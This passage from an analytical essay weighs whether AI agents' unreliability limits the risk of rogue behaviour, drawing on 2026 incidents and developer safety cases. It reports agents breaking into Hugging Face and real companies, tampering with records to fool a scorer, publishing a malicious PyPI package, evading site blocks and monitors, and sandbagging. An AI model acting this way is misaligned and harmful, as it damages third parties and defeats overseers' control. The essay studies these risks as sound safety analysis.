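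Smaller mistakes did end individual runs. One agent, urged on by another, tried a risky experiment and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others worked out that its run was over and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. In titotal's toy model, one AI's failure alerts people to all the others, but this failure alerted other agents, which then avoided the same mistake.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process shut them down. This was probably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, the agents had found nothing that would help them fool the scorer, but they had gained administrator-level access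 in several parts of Hugging Face's network less than 13 hours after running their first commands on its servers.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems using material that the earlier agents had left there. A security alert that day set off the investigation that led OpenAI to shut the agents down.

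### Cases that came to light later

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which its models entered the systems of three real organisations. The tests asked a model to break into a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access. The model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

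In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. It took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in each of these runs but carried on. Anthropic reports no mistake or defence that stopped it.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry for Python programs. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems. The model had run into many obstacles before publishing the package. For example, it needed a phone number, and after failing in several attempts to get money for one, it found another route.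 As at Hugging Face, the agent kept going because of a false belief. It had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

Unlike the other five runs, the last ended because the model itself stopped, not because of incompetence or a defence. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

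Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The company managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

An OpenAI agent also got into a website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. On 18 June it was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal test when the site blocked some of its requests. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. They held health statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

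OpenAI spotted the activity in August while reviewing its agents' past behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November, says OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, and officials read the email the next day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", and adds that the company had recently disclosed six other cases of misaligned behaviour.

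The UK's AISI caught its own incident much sooner. Between 25 and 28 July it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent created fake online identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI describes all the attempts as unsuccessful and does not settle how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

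Another case is too poorly documented to classify. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life, mentions that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, but not how the activity ended.

| Case | Role of the agents' own errors | What ended it | When the people running the agents noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
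| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Exposed an earlier stage; a false belief prolonged the attack | Probably an outside process, then Hugging Face's lockout | A week after the lockout |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one company | None reported that stopped it | No intervention reported | In a review on 23–24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5, harmful package | A false belief kept it going | PyPI removed the package | In the same review |
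| Anthropic's research model, one company | None reported that stopped it | The model stopped itself | In the same review |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare, June | None reported that stopped it | No intervention reported | About eight weeks later |
| AISI's tests, July | Unclear; the attempts failed | A maintainer refused the worst; AISI contained the rest | Within days |

None of these cases is known to have ended because of the agent's own error. Errors may still stop agents often, because an attempt that fails at once is seldom reported. OpenAI says that its agents also made various unsuccessful attempts to break into systems, and the first try at getting online on 8 May also failed. But that failure did the agents no harm, and others succeeded within three weeks. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against the self-defeat argument's third premise (that a failure ends the plan or exposes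 it to people who will stop it) than against its second (that agents fail at long tasks).

### How reassuring is the outcome?

In every documented case the activity eventually ended, and the known damage was limited. The agents were running in tests that lacked the safeguards developers put on commercial products. OpenAI says its product monitoring would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the public has to rely mainly on the companies' word for these claims.

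The delays are hard to blame on concealment, because the agents at Hugging Face were not trying very hard to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about getting past automatic security checks, but very little about avoiding human attention. The agents did tamper with records of their own actions, but they did so to fool the scorer, which was a program. OpenAI still took a week after the lockout to learn what they had done. An agent that meant to stay hidden from people might have gone unnoticed for longer.

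Extra copies didn't expose the attack either. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack quickly joined in. One declined because it judged the activity malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. The earlier calculation for many copies was based on the assumption that each additional copy made discovery more likely, which requires somebody to be watching or at least one copy to be willing to report the rest.

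### What the agents were working towards

Nobody has found a plan to gain power in any of these incidents. Wijk and colleagues judged that the main motive in the Hugging Face case was to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The reasoning of 97 showed interest in the scorer, and that of 89 showed interest in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic likewise saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

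In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare such agents to the genies of folklore, which grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. An agent told to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. They see no malice in this. They argue that filters for harmful requests cannot catch the problem, because the request was harmless, and they want a standard test of how often agents do what people mean. Without one, customers cannot compare agents on this quality as they can on programming.

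The Medicare case fits this description well, because someone asked for statistics and the agent fetched them from a place it had no permission to enter. The Hugging Face case fits less well. A genie misunderstands the wish, or pretends to, but many of these agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Some agents also gave up their chance of a good score to run experiments for the others, which no user had asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

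The agents also showed something close to power-seeking on a small scale. Of the 100 agents classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details, and some reasoned that more general capabilities would be useful to the group. They wanted access only as a means to a test score, so even an ordinary aim was enough to make them start collecting it.

The findings about motive are quite uncertain. Three people could not have read nearly all the material, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors, often sided with the agents they were reading about, and might have misled the investigators without being caught.

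An internal OpenAI research model did most of the damage and was used by about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents, and customers pay for both qualities. OpenAI acknowledges that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. The agents applied that persistence to a project that nobody had assigned, which is the kind of transfer that the challenge to the self-defeat argument predicts. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model. There was also no version without the training to compare it with, so nobody can say how much the training contributed.

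### A newer model in a simulated attack

AISI later compared two generations of OpenAI's models in a fully simulated environment, with no real systems at risk. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published in September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity were off.

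The result seems to contradict OpenAI's own test, in which only the newer model stayed within its authority. The two tests used different scenarios, and AISI tested a pre-release version. The models may also have recognised one test more easily than the other.

AISI's figures may also partly measure skill, since they count completed attacks. If both models attempted the attack in 40% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about one attempt in six and GPT-6 Astra in nearly three in four. The newer model would then be no more willing to break the rules, but much more likely to succeed when it tried. Publishing the number of attempts as well as completed attacks would show how much of the increase came from greater skill.

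### When defenders also make mistakes

Before the summer's incidents, a post called *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* had argued that even a mediocre AI might cause a catastrophe if people ignored early warnings, helped it openly, or left out safety measures to avoid a 2% increase in costs. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, though the post mostly concerns AIs only slightly better than people.) According to the post, stories about AI takeover feature brilliant AIs because their writers assume that people would defend themselves sensibly.

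The post supports this with blunders from the AI industry. At OpenAI, a programming mistake once reversed the reward in a training run, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text it was supposed to avoid. The staff were asleep and noticed only when the run was over. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting her messages.

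Careless defenders can help a rogue agent as much as a large gain in its reliability would. If an agent makes five noticeable mistakes and people have a 50% chance of acting on each one, they act on none of them about 3% of the time. If the chance is only 10%, they act on none of them 59% of the time. To do as well against the more alert defenders, the agent would have to make about 85% fewer noticeable mistakes.

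OpenAI's response before the break-in matches the post's description of human defenders. Staff saw the message board in May, let a run continue in June and restarted the tests in July. Other defenders did better. Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they first ran commands on its servers, PyPI removed the harmful package within about an hour, and a volunteer maintainer rejected code from an agent with false identities.

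One reader of the post argued that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely without superintelligence. The reader added that AI development depends on chip factories and research laboratories, so a badly run world might suffer a disaster that halts AI research but leaves survivors. The post does not explain in detail how ordinary blunders could lead to humans losing control. Its examples come from a search for blunders, so they cannot show how often defenders fail.

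Another reader and the author both hoped that a damaging near-miss would make organisations more careful. The summer of 2026 gives that hope some support. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and OpenAI's own review uncovered the Medicare breach. OpenAI also disabled ExploitGym and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicted that further escape attempts would not be news. That has been wrong so far, since the Medicare breach led Australia's prime minister to complain to the head of OpenAI. But organisations did not all become more careful at once. AISI's agents got onto the live internet only four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

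## Can safety arguments still rest on agents being unreliable?

In February 2026, Anthropic gave its best model's unreliability as one reason to think the model posed little risk. Two months later it had a more capable model and could no longer say that its best model lacked the skills to do serious harm. Its published risk assessments show how far a developer can use the self-defeat argument to justify releasing a model, and when it needs other reasons.

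### The self-defeat argument in official form

Engineers in safety-critical industries write safety cases. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, these are organised arguments, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues 2024) explains how AI developers could write them and sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. The first two columns of the table give that classification, and the third adds how more reliable agents would affect each argument.

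| Argument | Claim about the model | Effect of more reliable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nobody watching | Weakens the argument directly |
| Control | It could not cause one under the restrictions and monitoring in place | Weakens the argument unless the controls improve too |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one, but it consistently behaves as intended | Leaves the claim alone, but may make hidden aims harder to find |
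| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | Could strengthen the argument, if the advisers are also more reliable |

To make an inability argument, a red team (people who look for ways to cause harm, as an attacker would) lists plans an unrestricted model might use to cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out any of these plans. If the model fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on them, it presumably can't carry out the plans either. The developer must also argue that the training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, and that nobody else will find a much better strategy or harness than the red team did.

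A developer could use AISI's simulated network attack as a proxy task for an escape. An agent that always failed it would probably struggle to break out of a real developer's network. But Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed the attack, so a developer could not use the task to show that this model cannot escape.

The self-defeat argument is only partly an inability argument. An inability argument has to hold even if nobody is watching, but the self-defeat argument also relies on people noticing an agent's mistakes and shutting it down, which is a control argument. A developer that adopts the whole argument therefore needs its agents to make mistakes and its staff to catch them.

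Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and perhaps eventually on deference. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise predicts that inability and control arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because both require the system's abilities to stay below some threshold. Control arguments fail once a model is about as skilled as human experts, because a red team can no longer be confident that it has tried the model's best attack.

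### What Anthropic relied on

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In tests, the model sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had, or deleted files by accident, often in programming work that Anthropic had trained it heavily to do. Anthropic called this "indirect but non-negligible evidence" that the model was too unreliable to hide a harmful goal throughout many monitored tests.

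Anthropic's claim that a harmful plan would fail rested partly on the same unreliability. To carry out complex sabotage, Opus 4.6 would have to consistently avoid easily detected mistakes, and a few clear detections might lead Anthropic to modify the model or remove it from important work. Anthropic expected an attempted escape to "fail visibly much more often than it would succeed". Even an escaped copy might shut down because of technical errors or lack of money. This is very close to titotal's argument, but Anthropic also relied on its monitoring and on evidence that the model had no harmful goals.

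SHADE-Arena measures how well a model can complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. At that rate, a plan that required three such tasks would succeed about 0.6% of the time, if the tasks were independent. Anthropic said a score above 60% would clearly be a reason for concern. At 60%, the same plan would succeed about 22% of the time.

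By April, Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) makes a narrower case for it.

| | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work it can do, though not fully reliably | Tasks that take a specialist hours | Tasks that take a specialist hours or days |
| Ability to carry out the harmful plans considered | Limited ability to implement complex long-term plans | Possibly able to do every task involved, if unmonitored and free to fail and retry |
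| An attempted escape | Would usually fail visibly | Would not necessarily succeed the first time |
| Weight given to monitoring as protection against escape | Moderate | Weak |
| Overall risk | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models |

If anything, Anthropic was more confident in April that its monitoring would detect a failed escape. But it gave that monitoring less weight, perhaps because it expected fewer failed escapes to detect.

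Anthropic's safety argument still relied on Mythos Preview being unable to do the individual tasks secretly, reliably and without practice, though no longer on it being unable to do them at all. Anthropic also judged the model to be its best-aligned so far, yet probably the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

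People's distrust of agents is a further protection. Anthropic noted that its staff checked important research results because they didn't yet trust the model to get them right, and that these checks would also catch much deliberate sabotage. It expected this protection to weaken "as models become generally more reliable". Under the break-even rule, a developer that uses its own agents has the same incentive as a customer to stop checking them.

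Some later assessments rely partly on comparisons between models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August assessment described an internal model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" but said the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

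This kind of comparison is reasonable when two models are similar, but it repeats any mistake in the earlier assessment. Small differences can also add up. If time horizons grew by 20% with each of five successive models, the fifth model's horizon would be about 2.5 times the original.

These documents all come from one developer, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, which also casts doubt on the narrower claim that models can't act in secret.

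### Why tests struggle to show inability

An argument that a model is unable to do harm needs a test that the model fails. Once the model passes, the test no longer supports that argument, though passing doesn't show that the model could carry out a whole plan. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. METR had the same problem when it ran out of tasks long enough to measure leading models' time horizons.

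Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, and none thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. They said that it still struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual amount of ambiguity. But their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic called its case that the model fell short of the next danger level "more tenuous than for any previous model".

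Even consistent failure may be weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. If an agent fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. That many runs would be expensive for tasks that take a person days, and a 1% chance still matters if the agent can try repeatedly.

The result also depends on the harness. On a test of making code run faster, Anthropic set a threshold of a 300-fold speed-up, which it considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a new harness. This was more than twice its result with the standard harness, so the standard result must have been below the threshold. A developer that had tried only the standard harness would have underestimated the model.

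A model that recognises a test might also sandbag, or do badly on purpose. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Those tests measured behaviour rather than capability, so the figure is not a rate of sandbagging. But it means that reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to tell whether it thinks it is being tested.

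In the one example of something close to sandbagging, Mythos Preview had several solutions that scored unfairly well on a test of AI research ability, and it submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. Anthropic still considered sandbagging unlikely to explain its main results, partly because scores on the secret side tasks had risen plausibly from one model to the next. Faking that pattern would have required Mythos Preview to do only slightly better than its predecessors. However, it did worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret. Anthropic found this surprising and attributed it mainly to a weakness in how Mythos Preview handled manipulated conversations.

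Extra training on the test itself would make sandbagging harder, which is why Clymer and colleagues included it in the standard inability argument. Anthropic did not use such training for most of these tests because it feared that simply training a model to hide its reasoning from a monitor would make the model unrealistically good at it. Anthropic instead varied the instructions and tested a version of the model that refused fewer harmful requests, and neither change significantly raised the rate of undetected success. Anthropic had a sensible reason to omit the training, but without it the evidence is weaker than a full inability argument requires.

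The argument also becomes partly circular. Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview could not have hidden harmful goals because it did badly on tests of secrecy, but a model good at secrecy could have done badly on purpose. Anthropic avoids this circularity mainly by using records of real work inside the company, where the model had less reason to suspect a test. According to a post on Redwood Research's blog about Anthropic's claim that its assessment would have caught such a model, current assessments are not critical anyway, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

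### What failed attempts are worth as warnings

When an escape attempt fails, people learn that the model is willing to try before it can do harm by escaping. Anthropic has counted this as a safety benefit, writing that the reduction in risk from catching Opus 4.6 in an escape attempt "arguably outweighs" the damage a successful escape would do. It repeated the argument for Mythos Preview. The argument makes sense only while an escaped model can do little harm.

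Rising reliability could shorten the period in which such warnings appear. Suppose rogue agents start attempting a plan when they have a 1% chance of success, and the warning period ends when that chance reaches 50%. On a METR-type curve with *b* = 1, the agents' 50% horizon has to grow 99-fold over that period, which takes about 24 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. With a constant hazard, it has to grow only 6.6-fold, which takes about 10 months. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead, the two periods are about 46 and 19 months.

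An agent that judges its own chances well would leave even less warning time. If it waited for a 30% chance of success, the warning period on the fast trend would last only about three to four and a half months. If it waited for better than even odds, as in the earlier example based on Carlsmith's conditions, most first attempts would succeed.

Some evidence suggests that models could not yet do this in spring 2026. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt secret side tasks only when it was confident of avoiding detection. With the best-performing instructions, it attempted just one task in SHADE-Arena and succeeded about 35% of the time, much more often than usual. But in a second set of tasks, the same instructions made it attempt fewer tasks and succeed at a smaller share of them. A rogue model might also take an action at a chosen low rate to avoid showing the behaviour during testing,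 but the models Anthropic tested failed to do this under realistic conditions.

Competent agents can also provide warnings if people catch them. The incidents of 2026 support this view more than the idea that people learn from bungled attempts. Signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face led to little change, but the attack itself led developers to search their records and change their practices. The damage there was limited, though, and people could not learn in the same way from a successful takeover.

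Developers can look for warning signs before an accident by giving agents a chance to misbehave in a simulation, as AISI did with two OpenAI models. The danger is easier to see in such a test when the agent is more skilled, unless the agent recognises the simulation and behaves better because of it.

Real use can reveal problems that tests miss, as when early versions of Mythos Preview showed their most worrying behaviour during complex work inside Anthropic. The model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases it seemed to cover them up. Anthropic responded with new training that penalised such behaviour. In some exercises, the model started after it had apparently already done something wrong, and learned to admit this and avoid making matters worse. All the severe incidents Anthropic reported involved versions from before its most effective training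 changes.

An agent that reports its own misconduct would provide warnings however competent it was. Anthropic rewarded the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the task, so as not to teach it to hide its misconduct better. Anthropic's monitoring later found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to conceal them, in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's outputs. That is encouraging, but the monitoring could count only the cases it detected. Some of OpenAI's models have been less candid about their work. Nobody has shown that a model trained to admit ordinary misconduct would also admit to a plan that depends on secrecy.

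Greater reliability does make deliberate mistakes easier to notice, because an agent that makes many honest mistakes can hide deliberate ones among them. Anthropic once instructed ten models to behave in odd ways and had an automated auditor examine them. The auditor missed three, including one that was quietly doing research badly, which looked like ordinary weakness.

Suppose an agent normally fails 10% of its tasks and starts failing another 1% of them on purpose. People who knew its normal failure rate would need to check about 3,600 tasks to clearly distinguish the increase from chance. If it normally failed only 1%, they would need to check about 400. A shop that had stopped checking its bookkeeping agent's work would have no results to compare.
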